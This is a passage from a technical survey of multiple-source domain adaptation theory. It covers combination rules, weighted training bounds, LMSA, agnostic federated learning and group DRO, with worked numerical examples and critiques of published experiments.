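Using substitute labels loosens the loss bound by an amount that depends on ε′, the largest average loss, on any source, between that source's predictor and the substitute labels. For losses that obey the triangle inequality, the substitute labels are within ε + ε′ of the true ones on each source. The search can find a z with a loss of at most ε′ + δ against the substitute labels, and therefore at most ε + 2ε′ + δ against the true ones. The company can measure ε′ without any true labels.

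During the search, Hoffman and colleagues treated each sample as its source's whole input distribution. For a sentence that occurs in only one sample, the rule and the substitute label both equal that source's prediction, apart from smoothing, and the loss is zero whatever z is, so only sentences that occur in more than one sample help to determine z.

### Replacing frequencies with a source classifier

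A source classifier can stand in for the frequencies because the rule uses only the ratios between the D_i(x). Suppose source i makes up a share π_i of the classifier's training data, and let p(i|x) be the classifier's probability that x came from source i. If these probabilities are right, Bayes' rule gives

p(i|x) = π_i D_i(x) / Σ_j π_j D_j(x)

Solving for D_i(x) gives p(i|x)/π_i times a sum that is the same for every source. This sum cancels from the rule, so the weight on predictor i is

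z_i [p(i|x)/π_i] / Σ_j z_j [p(j|x)/π_j]

For example, two sources might have equal z and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the classifier might output 0.8 and 0.2 for a post. The ratios are then 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 and 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the weights are about 0.31 and 0.69. Without the correction they would be 0.8 and 0.2, which reverses the ranking. The post is 2.25 times as common in the second source, and the classifier gives the first source the higher output only because it was trained on nine times as much data from there.

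Cortes and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming equal shares. Their conversion divides by the classifier's average output for source i over the pooled data, which equals π_i if the classifier is perfect. Otherwise, dividing by this average is better than dividing by π_i, because the implied frequencies of each source then sum to 1. If the training procedure gives extra weight to small sources, π_i must be the share after that weighting.

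The search for z works as before, with an adjusted pair of convex functions. The estimate of the loss on source i weights each pooled labelled example in proportion to p(i|x)/π_i.

A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows why density estimates can fail. Most of the first source is a wide cloud around −20, and 10% is a narrow peak at 0. The second source has narrow peaks at 3 and 5, and about 5% of it is also at 0. Inputs near 0 are therefore more common in the first source, whose predictor labels them correctly, while the second source's predictor mislabels them. Kernel density estimation uses the same width for all its kernels, and the width that suits the wide cloud flattens the first source's peak at 0. With 1,000 samples, the estimated density near 0 is higher for the second source. A source classifier with a single cut-off near 0.3 separated the two sources well enough for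 the rule to reach about 100% accuracy.

### The experiments of 2018 and 2020

Both papers tested the rule on three collections of digit images: SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), MNIST and USPS (both handwritten). Each source predictor was a small convolutional network. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Predictor | SVHN | MNIST | USPS | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN network | 92.3 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 84.2 |
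| MNIST network | 15.7 | 99.2 | 79.7 | 41.0 |
| USPS network | 16.7 | 62.3 | 96.6 | 32.9 |
| Fixed average, equal weights | 75.7 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 80.7 |
| Rule with density estimates | 91.4 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| Rule with source classifier | 92.3 | 99.2 | 96.6 | 94.3 |
| One network trained on all the data | 90.9 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 93.3 |

The fixed average did worse on the full test set than the SVHN network alone, because 68% of those images come from SVHN. The rule slightly outperformed a network with access to all the training data. Hoffman and colleagues report that fitting z took seconds on one processor. The comparison between the two versions of the rule is less reliable, because Cortes and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images per source but copied the density results from the 2018 paper, which used 200 to fit z.

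With the source classifier, the accuracy on each collection equals that of its own network. The classifier probably recognised almost every image's source, since SVHN is in colour and the three collections differ in image size. If so, the test shows that sending each image to the right network works, but provides little evidence about z. Neither paper's comparisons include the obvious baseline, the distribution-weighted rule with all components of z equal.

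Hoffman and colleagues also used 4,110 pictures of office objects in 31 categories, taken from Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. The rule averaged 84.7% over seven test sets, compared with 83.6% for a jointly trained network, 81.6% for the fixed average and 70.7% for the best single network.

On product reviews, the quality of the source information made a visible difference. These are the mean squared errors from the 2020 paper:

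| Test reviews | That type's own predictor | Fixed average | Rule with kernel densities | Rule with source classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| DVDs | 1.77 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.76 |
| Electronics | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| Kitchen goods | 1.42 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| All four equally | – | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.59 |

With kernel densities, the rule only tied with the fixed average on the even mixture. Its error on DVDs was also above the largest home error of 1.77, which the theory rules out when the distributions are exact and z is well chosen. In the 2018 experiments, which used language models as densities, the rule had clearly beaten the fixed average. Hoffman and colleagues also compared the rule in those experiments with kernel mean matching, which reweights source data to resemble unlabelled target data and trains a new predictor for every target.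 Although kernel mean matching used the target's inputs, its error on the even mixture was 1.82, against 1.61 for the rule.

In the last test, the models predicted whether a person earns over $50,000, with people who hold doctorates as one source and everyone else as the other. With 400 training samples from each source, the classifier version raised accuracy on people without doctorates from 76.4% to 80.5%. Both versions were about 70% accurate on people with doctorates.

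### Routing between language models

In *Domain Adaptation for Robust Model Routing*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues apply the theory to choosing which of several language models should answer a prompt. They think the difference-of-convex program may not suit this setting, so they instead train a router that gives each model a probability of receiving the prompt. Each domain's expert is the model that scores best there.

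Training is a game played in rounds. In each round, the algorithm draws a prompt from each domain, obtains scores for all the experts' answers, and compares the router's expected score with that of the domain's own expert. Domains where the router scores lower gain weight in the next update. The update as printed has the opposite sign, which would reduce their weight. The final router is the average of the routers from all rounds, which works because the expected score is linear in the router's probabilities.

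The resulting bound holds for every mixture of the domains. The router's shortfall against the best single model is at most the weighted average of the experts' shortfalls on their own domains, plus terms that shrink with more prompts and more rounds. For a mixture dominated by one domain, the sampling term depends on how many prompts that domain supplied. The proof requires a convex class of routers that contains the distribution-weighted rule for every z, a condition that a neural network might not satisfy, but the method does not require estimating a density or computing z. The later conference paper, *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains*, gives the same kind of guarantee.

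Dann and colleagues tested the method on five datasets and 11 open models, scoring answers by their overlap with a reference text. They compared it with the same router trained on fixed, equal domain weights. Adjusting the weights reduced the worst shortfall against the domain's expert in all four configurations, in one case from 1.65 to 0.49. But when measured against the best model for each prompt, the shortfall in one configuration rose from 4.60 to 7.09.

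Cortes and colleagues' 2026 framework for combining generative models bounds how much worse the combination can do on new text than on the sample. The bound contains a factor e^M, where M limits how improbable a text can be under the models. If each word of a 100-word text has probability 0.1, that factor is at least 10^100, so the bound is useless for ordinary documents. Cortes and colleagues also argue that combining models can beat retraining one model on all the data, because the retrained model's average error over the datasets cannot fall below a measure of how much the datasets differ. But the identity behind this limit holds for every model, including the combined one.

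Another approach merges models by averaging their parameters, which gives one set of weights for all inputs. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a few recent bounds for merging but still calls rigorous theoretical foundations "a critical priority".

### Signs of failure

**Unequal losses after fitting.** Measuring the finished rule's loss on held-out labelled examples from each source tests the fit. If one source's loss is well above the z-weighted average, the search has failed or the fitting sample was too small. A loss well below the average is harmless if that source's z_i is tiny, as in the example with inputs a and b.

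Equal losses are not enough, because they can all be equally bad. The proof for known mixtures provides a second check. If the input distributions are exact and the sources label inputs the same way, the rule's z-weighted average loss cannot exceed the z-weighted average of the predictors' home losses, apart from smoothing. If it does, more searching won't help, because either the source information is wrong or the sources label differently. The kernel-density column in the review table fails this check. Its errors equal the home errors for kitchen goods and exceed them for the other three product types, so the average is too high unless z puts all its weight on kitchen goods. Some of the gap may be chance, but the classifier version shows no such excess.

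Even an accurate source classifier can give the wrong combination weights if it is badly calibrated. When the held-out data has the same shares as the training data, about 80% of the held-out posts that the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 for the first country should come from that country. If the right probabilities for a post are 0.6 and 0.4, but an overconfident classifier outputs 0.99 and 0.01, it still picks the more likely country. With equal shares and equal z, however, the second predictor's weight drops from 40% to 1%.

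Calibration on source data also doesn't show that the classifier is calibrated on posts unlike any in the sources. Its probabilities sum to 1 even for a post that no source would contain, so the rule will combine the predictors as usual even though the weights have no basis.

**The weights can change sharply between similar inputs.** Suppose the company models posts as independently drawn words, and a place name is 20 times as common in the first country as in the second. Adding that name to a post with equal weights changes them to 95% and 5%. The difference in frequency may be real, but the name often has nothing to do with whether the post is acceptable. The company can swap names and spellings in a sample of posts and count how often the final label changes. The change in weights does no harm if the predictors agree on a post, but if they disagree, the place name decides the label. In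 that case, a source classifier with fewer features or a stronger penalty on large coefficients may be safer.

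## Training one predictor on pooled labelled data

If the company has kept its raters' verdicts from the three countries, it can pool the labelled posts and train one new classifier on all of them instead of combining finished classifiers. This doesn't require estimates of input frequencies. The company gives each country j a non-negative training weight α_j, with the weights summing to 1. It then picks the predictor h that minimizes the weighted training error Σ_j α_j L(S_j, h), where S_j is the sample from country j.

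### Two bounds for weighted training

Ben-David and colleagues prove two bounds for this predictor, which we can call ĥ. Let m be the total number of labelled posts, β_j the share of them that comes from source j, and g_T the best predictor in H for the target. For weights fixed in advance, their Theorem 4 states that with probability at least 1 − δ

L(D_T, ĥ, f_T) ≤ L(D_T, g_T, f_T) + V(α) + Σ_j α_j [ d_HΔH(D_j, D_T) + 2J_j ]

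where J_j is the joint error of source j and the target, and V(α) is the sampling term:

V(α) = 4 √( (Σ_j α_j²/β_j) × (2d log(2(m+1)) + log(4/δ)) / m )

Theorem 5 has the same first two terms, but it treats the weighted sources as a single population D_α = Σ_j α_j D_j. The last sum becomes

d_HΔH(D_α, D_T) + 2J_α

where J_α is the lowest sum of target error and α-weighted source error that any one predictor in H achieves.

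Both proofs follow the same steps. By the one-source bound, a predictor's target error differs from its error on source j by at most ½ d_HΔH(D_j, D_T) + J_j, so its target error differs from its weighted source error by at most the weighted average of these amounts. Each proof applies this twice, first to bound ĥ's target error in terms of its weighted source error, and later to bound g_T's weighted source error in terms of its target error. Between these two steps, it uses the fact that ĥ has the lowest weighted error on the training data.

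The constants above come from the proofs in the paper's appendix. The main text states smaller sampling terms, about a quarter as large for Theorem 4 and half as large for Theorem 5, but the paper does not prove those versions.

### What uneven weights cost

The sum Σ_j α_j²/β_j has its minimum value of 1 when each source's weight α_j equals its share β_j of the data, so that every labelled post counts equally. Any other weights raise the sum and so reduce the effective sample size, which is m divided by the sum.

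Suppose one source has 900 labels and another has 100. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the effective sample size is the full 1,000. With equal weights, the sum is 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 = 2.78, so the effective sample size is 1,000/2.78, or about 360. With all the weight on the smaller source, it is 100.

This is because each source's weight is divided among its own labels. Under equal weights, each label in the small source counts nine times as much as a label in the large one, so the weighted error depends heavily on which 100 posts were drawn, and the large source's 900 labels can't average out that noise.

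### Distance to each source, or to their mixture

Weights that reduce the effective sample size can still be worth using if they bring the training data closer to the target. The two theorems measure closeness differently. Suppose the first source contains only posts about politics, the second only posts about sport, and the target is half politics and half sport. If some pair of predictors disagrees exactly on political posts, each source has a divergence of 1 from the target. Theorem 4 then adds 1 to the bound for every choice of α, so the bound is useless. In Theorem 5, the divergence is zero with equal weights, because the weighted mixture of the sources has the same input distribution as the target.

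A third source can make the pairwise approach's weights worse. *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the target is an even mixture of the first two sources, and a third source that contributes nothing to the target is as far from it as the other two. If all three have the same number of labels, a method that looks only at pairwise distances must weight them equally, although the right weights are a half, a half and zero.

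In return for the smaller divergence, Theorem 5 requires a single predictor that does well on the target and all the heavily weighted sources, while Theorem 4 allows a different predictor for each source. Suppose two sources come from different countries, and 20% of the posts in each are football chants, which raters in the first country reject and raters in the second accept. The target has no chants, and the posts are otherwise alike. If H contains both countries' labelling functions, each J_j is zero. But any single predictor mislabels each chant for one country or the other, so J_α is 0.1 when the sources have equal weights. The divergence is 0.4 in both theorems, so Theorem 4 adds 0.4 to the bound and Theorem 5 adds 0.6.

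J_α is at least the weighted average of the J_j, and the combined divergence is at most the weighted average of the pairwise divergences, so either bound can be the tighter one.

Suppose we have 90,000 labelled posts from a country where slang makes up 10% of traffic and 10,000 from one where it makes up 90%. Slang makes up 60% of the target, and the posts are otherwise alike. The table shows the whole trade-off, using Theorem 5 with d = 10 and 95% confidence and leaving out J_α.

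| Weights | Effective sample size | Sampling term | Slang in the weighted data | Divergence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.20 | 18% | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 36,000 | 0.33 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.375, 0.625 | 24,600 | 0.40 | 60% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0, 1 | 10,000 | 0.63 | 90% | 0.60 | 1.23 |

The best weights in this case match the target exactly but waste three quarters of the labels. For the same data, the sum in Theorem 4 is at least 1.12.

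### When to stop using source data

If the company pays for some ratings in the fourth country, it can add them to the pool as one more source whose divergence from the target is zero. For one source plus the target, with weight α on the target labels, Ben-David and colleagues work out which α minimises the bound. Write A for half the divergence plus the joint error, and n for the number of target labels. If constants and logarithms are left out, the part of the bound that depends on α is

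√( d (α²/n + (1 − α)²/m_S) ) + (1 − α) A

where m_S is the number of source labels. Once n reaches d/A², the best α is 1, and even an unlimited supply of source data only makes the bound worse. For d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, which roughly match their review data, the threshold is 3,130 target labels. Below it, the best weighting uses both. With 1,000 target labels and 10,000 source labels, the target gets 27% of the weight, so each target label counts almost four times as much as a source label.

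(The paper also describes a second threshold, below which a small source sample isn't worth using even when target labels are scarce. Its formula doesn't support this. With 1,000 target labels and 10 source labels, the best weight on the source is 0.4%, which is small but not zero.)

The threshold of 3,130 leaves out the theorem's constants and logarithms. With these included and 10,000 source labels, it rises to about 340,000. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026), which chooses training weights by minimising a similar bound, has the same problem because the bound holds only up to constant factors, so it doesn't determine how much sampling error should count relative to bias. Someone has to choose that ratio, usually by testing on held-out data.

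The threshold also depends on how the theory measures bias. *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) finds that using every available source sample is optimal when the weights can be chosen freely. It assumes that the sources' parameters are close to the target's and measures error by relative entropy, which behaves like a squared distance when errors are small. A small weight w on a source then adds bias in proportion to w² but reduces variance in proportion to w, so some small weight always helps. In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, the bias is proportional to w itself, so from the first label on it can outweigh the reduction in variance. Their threshold therefore describes the worst case and does not show that source data will hurt a particular classifier.

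### The apparel experiment

Ben-David and colleagues tested the trade-off on Amazon reviews, with apparel as the target and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as sources. They trained linear classifiers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. For each source they varied α from 0 to 1 and compared the classifier's test error with an approximate version of the bound. They also varied, one at a time, the source's distance from the target, the number of target labels and the number of source labels.

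The approximate bound had the same shape as the test error, roughly convex in α, and in every case the α that minimised the bound gave a low test error. The best α increased with the number of target labels. With enough target labels, ignoring the source data was best, however many source labels there were.

For books and DVDs, the distance term in the bound was by itself well above 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss, even after several simplifications that made the bound smaller. The researchers dropped the constants and the logarithm from the sampling term, treated the joint error as zero, and estimated the divergence with a domain classifier, which gives too low a figure. The experiment is evidence that one can choose α by minimising such an expression, but not that the expression limits the error. It also combined target labels with only one source at a time, so it didn't test the weights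 for several sources in Theorems 4 and 5.

### Using target labels to choose the weights

With several sources, a few target labels can do more good in choosing the weights than in training. Mansour and colleagues start from a version of discrepancy that includes the labels. The labelled discrepancy between two populations is the largest difference, over all h in H, between the loss of h on one and its loss on the other, each measured against that population's own labels. With it, the bound for weights α needs no joint error:

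L(D_T, ĥ, f_T) ≤ L(D_T, g_T, f_T) + E(α)

where E(α) is a sampling term like V(α) plus twice the labelled discrepancy between D_α and the target. Differences in labelling no longer hide in J, because the discrepancy counts them.

The obvious plan is to estimate this discrepancy from the target labels and minimise E(α). But the estimate has an error of order √(d/n), which is as large as the error from training on the n target labels alone, so the source data brings no guaranteed gain. Mansour and colleagues avoid estimating the discrepancy at all. Their algorithm, LMSA, works like this:

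1. List a grid of possible weights, for example all those in steps of 1%.
2. For each set of weights, train a predictor on the weighted source data.
3. Measure every predictor's loss on the n target labels, and keep the one with the lowest loss.

Suppose that every possible α lies within ε of some point on the grid, adding up the differences over the k sources. If the loss never exceeds M, their Theorem 2 states that the result's target loss exceeds that of g_T by at most

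E(α*) + 2εM + 2M √( k log(k/(δε)) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here α* is the best possible choice of weights, which the learner doesn't know. The last term is the cost of not knowing it. It depends on the number of sources but not on d, because the target labels only have to pick a winner from a list.

For the company's three sources, a grid in steps of 1% has 5,151 candidates. With 1,000 target labels, the theorem's last term is 32 percentage points at 95% confidence. Counting the candidates directly gives a tighter limit of 12 points. For a classifier with d = 10 trained on the same 1,000 labels, the one-population bound from the first section gives a margin of 42 points. For d = 1,601, that bound is too large to be informative.

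Mansour and colleagues also prove that extra error of order √(k/n) is unavoidable in some problems, even with unlimited source data. In their construction, the sources come in pairs that give opposite labels to one particular input. The learner needs target labels to find out which source in each of the k/2 pairs has more weight in the target.

The practical drawback is the number of training runs. Trying every combination of weights takes 5,151 runs for three sources in steps of 1%, and 92,378 runs for ten sources in steps of 10%. A second version, LMSA-MIN-MAX, adjusts the weights and the predictor together by gradient steps, but it is not guaranteed to converge to the best answer.

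In an artificial regression problem with four sources and 100 features, 50 target examples were enough to bring LMSA-MIN-MAX's loss to 5.15 (in thousandths), against 4.47 for a learner who knew the true weights. Training on the 50 target examples alone gave 13.16. The main experiment used four collections of digit images. Each in turn was the target with 1,280 labelled images, and the other three were sources with 20,000 each. MNIST-M is MNIST with coloured patches. The figures are accuracy in percent:

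| Training method | MNIST | MNIST-M | SVHN | SynthDigits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources pooled | 98.4 | 67.2 | 81.1 | 87.2 |
| Target labels only | 96.4 | 86.3 | 77.7 | 88.5 |
| Sources and target pooled | 98.6 | 74.8 | 85.4 | 90.6 |
| Weights from pairwise distances | 98.4 | 84.6 | 86.3 | 90.5 |
| LMSA | 98.5 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 91.5 |
| LMSA-MIN-MAX | 98.0 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 91.7 |

On MNIST-M, adding 60,000 source images to the 1,280 target images lowered accuracy by more than 11 points. Pooling can be much worse than training on the target images alone, but weighting the sources properly made them useful. On the other three targets, plain pooling was within about 1.3 points of the best method. For the last three rows, the researchers tried two ways of using the target labels and reported the better one, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

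### Choosing the weights from estimated distances

The fourth row of the table is the method of Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*. They had a different worry, that some sources might be careless or malicious, such as bad workers on a crowdsourcing site. They estimate each source's labelled discrepancy from a small trusted sample of the target and choose the α that minimises

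Σ_j α_j disc_j + c √( Σ_j α_j²/m_j )

where m_j is the number of labels from source j. A large constant c gives every label the same weight, whatever its quality. As c approaches zero, all the weight goes to the closest source. They choose c by cross-validation on the trusted sample. The method takes one training run for the final predictor instead of thousands, and each source can compute its own discrepancy without handing over its data. But the distances are pairwise, so it fails in the example with politics and sport.

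*Domain Aggregation Networks for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wen, Greiner and Schuurmans, 2019) proposes DARN, a method that needs no target labels. DARN gives each source a score g_j, which is the predictor's current loss on that source plus the source's unlabelled discrepancy from the target. It then minimises Σ_j α_j g_j + τ √(Σ_j α_j²), where τ has the same role as c. In the solution, each α_j is proportional to the amount by which g_j falls below a cut-off, and sources above the cut-off get zero weight. For scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, τ = 0.3 gives weights of 62%, 38% and 0%, while τ = 1 gives 43%, 37% and 19%. A binary search finds the cut-off quickly, so DARN can recompute the weights at every training step. At the same time, it trains the network's features to make source and target hard to tell apart.

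On Amazon reviews, DARN averaged 83.6% accuracy, against 82.6% for a network trained on the pooled sources and 85.7% for one trained on labelled target reviews. On the four digit collections it averaged 83.4%, against 77.7% and 94.5% for the corresponding networks. On MNIST-M it reached 67.1%, up from 60.8% for the pooled network but about 20 points below LMSA, which used 1,280 target labels in a broadly similar set-up. A modest number of labels makes it possible to check whether a predictor classifies the coloured digits correctly, which the unlabelled discrepancy does not.

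Deng, Kuzborskij and Mahdavi (2023), in *Mixture Weight Estimation and Model Prediction in Multi-source Multi-target Domain Adaptation*, use target labels again, but look for the weights and the worst-case predictor at the same time. They minimise over α the largest value, over h, of

Σ_j α_j |target loss of h − loss of h on source j|

plus a penalty for uneven weights. One h now has to be bad for all the sources together, which makes this distance at most as large as the pairwise one. It doesn't solve the problem with politics and sport, however. A predictor that is right about politics and wrong about sport has a loss of 0 on one source, 1 on the other and 1/2 on the target. Both differences are 1/2, and the absolute values keep them from cancelling, so the distance is 1/2 for every α.

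Deng and colleagues' algorithm takes small random batches of data and moves h to increase the expression and α to decrease it. It keeps a running estimate of each loss difference to correct the bias from using small batches. They prove that the algorithm reaches a stationary point, but maximizing over h isn't a concave problem for neural networks, so the search may miss the worst h and make a source look closer than it is. Their test used 15 sources of 100 MNIST digits each, in three groups with different digits. The learned weights gave between 55% and 80% accuracy on four targets and beat both equal weights and target-only training every time. All the reported accuracies are within 0.1 percentage points of a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 test images per target, and each source had 20 test images. If that was the test size, the lead over the better baseline was one to three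 images per target.

These methods all choose α after looking at the data, whereas Theorems 4 and 5 hold for weights fixed in advance. With a few sources, this can easily be fixed by requiring the bound to hold simultaneously at every point of a grid of weights, which adds a term inside the square root that grows only like k log(1/ε). If every example has its own weight, the grid has so many points that the bound becomes meaningless, as *Best-Effort Adaptation* (Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri, 2023) points out. The bound in that paper covers all weightings close to a reference weighting, such as equal weights on the target examples and none on the source, and adds a penalty that grows with the distance from it. The paper also shows that the discrepancy term is necessary, because for some predictor in the class, the target loss exceeds the weighted training loss by almost the full labelled discrepancy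 times the total weight on source data, apart from sampling error.

### Mixing data for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice when they decide how much web text, code and scientific writing to train on. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about these models, traces the analysis of data mixtures back to Ben-David, Mansour and their colleagues. Some recent work uses bounds of this kind. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) derives a bound that increases with the average discrepancy between pairs of domains, and uses it to sort the domains into groups for fine-tuning in stages. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) bounds the loss of a model trained on a mix of real and synthetic text in terms of the discrepancy between the two.

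Other work measures the target loss directly on small models, which is closer to LMSA's approach. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) uses models with 280 million parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens, to rank mixtures for billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The survey also describes data mixing laws, which are formulas fitted to results from small models and short runs that predict how a large model will perform on an untried mixture. The weak point of these methods is their assumption that the ranking of mixtures stays the same as models grow, which none of the bounds above covers.

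*MixMin* (2025) removes the search over trained models. A large enough model trained on text from k sources, mixed with weights α_j, will reproduce the weighted average of the sources' probabilities, Σ_j α_j p_j(x). Its cross-entropy on the target is the average of −log Σ_j α_j p_j(x), which is convex in α. MixMin therefore uses little compute to train one model per source as an estimate of p_j, then finds the best weights by convex minimisation on a sample of target text. In the experiments, it beat earlier methods on language modelling and chemistry tasks.

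For predicting labels from inputs, the argument works only if all the sources have the same input distribution. Otherwise the best predictor for the pooled data is the distribution-weighted rule, whose loss is not convex in the weights. The paper gives image classification as an example the argument doesn't cover, and classifying the company's posts would be another.

The theory above also treats a weight as a number that multiplies a loss, but in a long training run, a high weight on a small source often means showing the model the same text many times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studied this with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, mixing a scarce target source, such as Swahili or mathematical web pages, with generic text that never ran out. Repeating the scarce text helped at first but eventually did harm. A developer can also separate how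 often a source appears from how much each appearance counts. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (2025) points out that examples from a source full of near-duplicates give similar gradients, so training needs fewer of them. The effective sample size ignores this redundancy because it counts 900 near-identical posts as 900 independent ones.

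## Training when the target mixture is unknown

Every method in the last section for choosing training weights needed data from the target, even if only unlabelled posts. Suppose the company has to train its classifier before it knows where the site will open next. It expects the new audience to be a mixture of its three countries but doesn't know which mixture, so it wants one classifier with a low loss on all of them. The fixed-point theorem showed that some combination of existing predictors has this property. With labelled data, the company can instead search a whole predictor class for a classifier that has it.

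### The worst mixture is a single source

As the first section noted, the loss of a fixed predictor h on a mixture is the weighted average of its losses on the sources:

L(D_λ, h) = λ_1 L(D_1, h) + … + λ_k L(D_k, h)

D_i covers posts and their labels, so the formula also holds if countries label the same post differently, provided that each country's labels enter the mixture along with its posts.

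The right-hand side is linear in λ. It is a weighted average of the source losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If a classifier has losses of 5%, 8% and 20% in the three countries, a mixture with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives a loss of 8.9%. The loss reaches its maximum of 20% only when all the weight is on the third country. Training for every mixture is therefore the same as minimizing the largest loss on any single source.

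The worst-case loss is lower if the company can rule out extreme mixtures. If no country will supply more than half of the target's posts, the worst case is an equal mixture of the second and third countries, with a loss of 14%.

### Agnostic federated learning

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, turned this into a training method. In federated learning, a server trains one model on data that stay with many clients, such as phones. The usual objective is the average loss over all the data, which gives client i a weight of m_i/m, its share of the examples. But a phone may take part only when it is online or charging, so these shares need not match how people will use the model. Mohri and colleagues instead solve

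min over h in H of max over λ in Λ of Σ_i λ_i L(S_i, h)

where Λ is the set of mixtures to guard against, which can be all of them.

Training on pooled data and minimising the worst loss on any source can give different predictors, even with unlimited data. For example, two sources might contain only ratings of the same post. Raters in the first always reject it, and raters in the second reject it half the time. A predictor outputs a probability p of rejection, and the loss is cross-entropy. With equal amounts of data from each source, three quarters of all labels are "reject", so pooled training sets p to 0.75. The loss is then 0.29 on the first source and 0.84 on the second. Minimising the worst loss sets p to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69 on both.

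Their Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H and every λ in Λ satisfy

L(D_λ, h) ≤ Σ_i λ_i L(S_i, h) + 2R(λ) + Mε′ + M √( (Σ_i λ_i²/β_i) log(N/δ) / (2m) )

M is the largest possible loss, and β_i is source i's share of the m examples. R(λ) is the Rademacher complexity of the losses when each example from source i has weight λ_i/m_i. N is the size of a grid with a point within ε′ of every λ in Λ. The sum Σ_i λ_i²/β_i, which the paper calls skewness, determined the effective sample size in the last section and also appears in the VC bound on R(λ).

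If Λ contains all mixtures, the skewness can be as large as m divided by the smallest m_i. (The paper prints 1/m_i, omitting the m.) The smallest sample therefore limits the guarantee. Suppose the three countries have 90,000, 9,000 and 1,000 labels, and d is 10. Applying the one-population bound to each country, with 95% confidence overall, gives margins of 5, 15 and 38 percentage points. A guarantee for every mixture must cover the third country alone, so its margin must be 38 points.

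*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) raises this problem for phones, which typically hold a few hundred examples each. Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping clients into larger domains. They also subtract a multiple of Σ_i (λ_i − β_i)²/β_i from the objective, where λ_i is domain i's weight in the mixture and β_i is its share of the data. This gives less weight to mixtures far from the data shares. If the multiple is very large, the method reduces to ordinary pooled training.

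If the target is not a mixture, the bound grows by M times the L1 distance to the nearest mixture in Λ, so it has all the faults of that distance. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an optimal-transport cost, for losses that change gradually with a network's features.

### The minimax algorithm

The training problem is a game between a learner, who chooses the predictor's parameters w, and an opponent, who chooses λ. The algorithm lets both improve a little at a time:

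1. Start from any w and any λ in Λ, such as equal weights.
2. Pick a source at random, with equal chances, and one labelled example from it. The loss on this example times k is the estimated gradient for that source's λ_i. The estimate for the other sources is zero.
3. Draw one example from each source, and add up the gradients of their losses in w, weighted by λ. With many sources, it is cheaper to pick one source with probabilities λ and use a single example from it.
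4. Move w a small step downhill and λ a small step uphill. If either leaves its permitted set, replace it with the nearest point in the set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, and output the average of all the w.

The derivative of the objective with respect to λ_i is the loss on source i, so sources with high loss gain weight and have more influence on the next updates to w.

If the loss is convex in w, the worst training loss of the output approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√T. The constants are large, so with three sources and losses of at most 1, the part of the bound due to λ takes about a million rounds to fall to 0.01. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

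Mohri and colleagues compared the method with pooled training on three tasks: predicting whether a person has a high income, recognising clothing in pictures, and predicting the next word in a text. They measured performance on the text task by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy per word, where lower is better.

| Test data | Pooled training | Worst-source training |
|---|---|---|
| Income, people with doctorates (accuracy) | 69.6% | 71.5% |
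| Income, everyone else | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Clothing, shirts (accuracy) | 71.2% | 74.5% |
| Clothing, pullovers | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Clothing, T-shirts | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Text, documents (perplexity) | 97.0 | 86.3 |
| Text, conversation | 62.5 | 78.5 |

Accuracy on the worst-served source improved every time. In the income data, judging from the overall accuracies, people with doctorates make up about 1% of the test set. The method raised accuracy by two points for them but lowered it by two points for the other 99%. This is worthwhile only if the target might really consist of people with doctorates, or if the company owes each group equal care regardless of its size.

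### The same objective for deep networks

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, point out that group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is an equivalent problem. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to deep networks in 2019. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, so every group's training loss is close to zero and there is no worst group to favour. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO helped the worst group on new data once they added strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large parameters or stopping training early.

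Much of the later theory concerns how many samples the optimisation needs. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) uses ideas from bandit problems, where a player sees only the payoff of the option chosen, and gives a lower bound as well as algorithms. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) also treats the opponent as a bandit player, so each round needs only one sample for each side. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that fewer samples are enough when only a few groups at a time have clearly higher losses than the rest. Worst-group training has also been applied to models of human preferences, which the next section covers.

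### Why sampling on demand is cheaper

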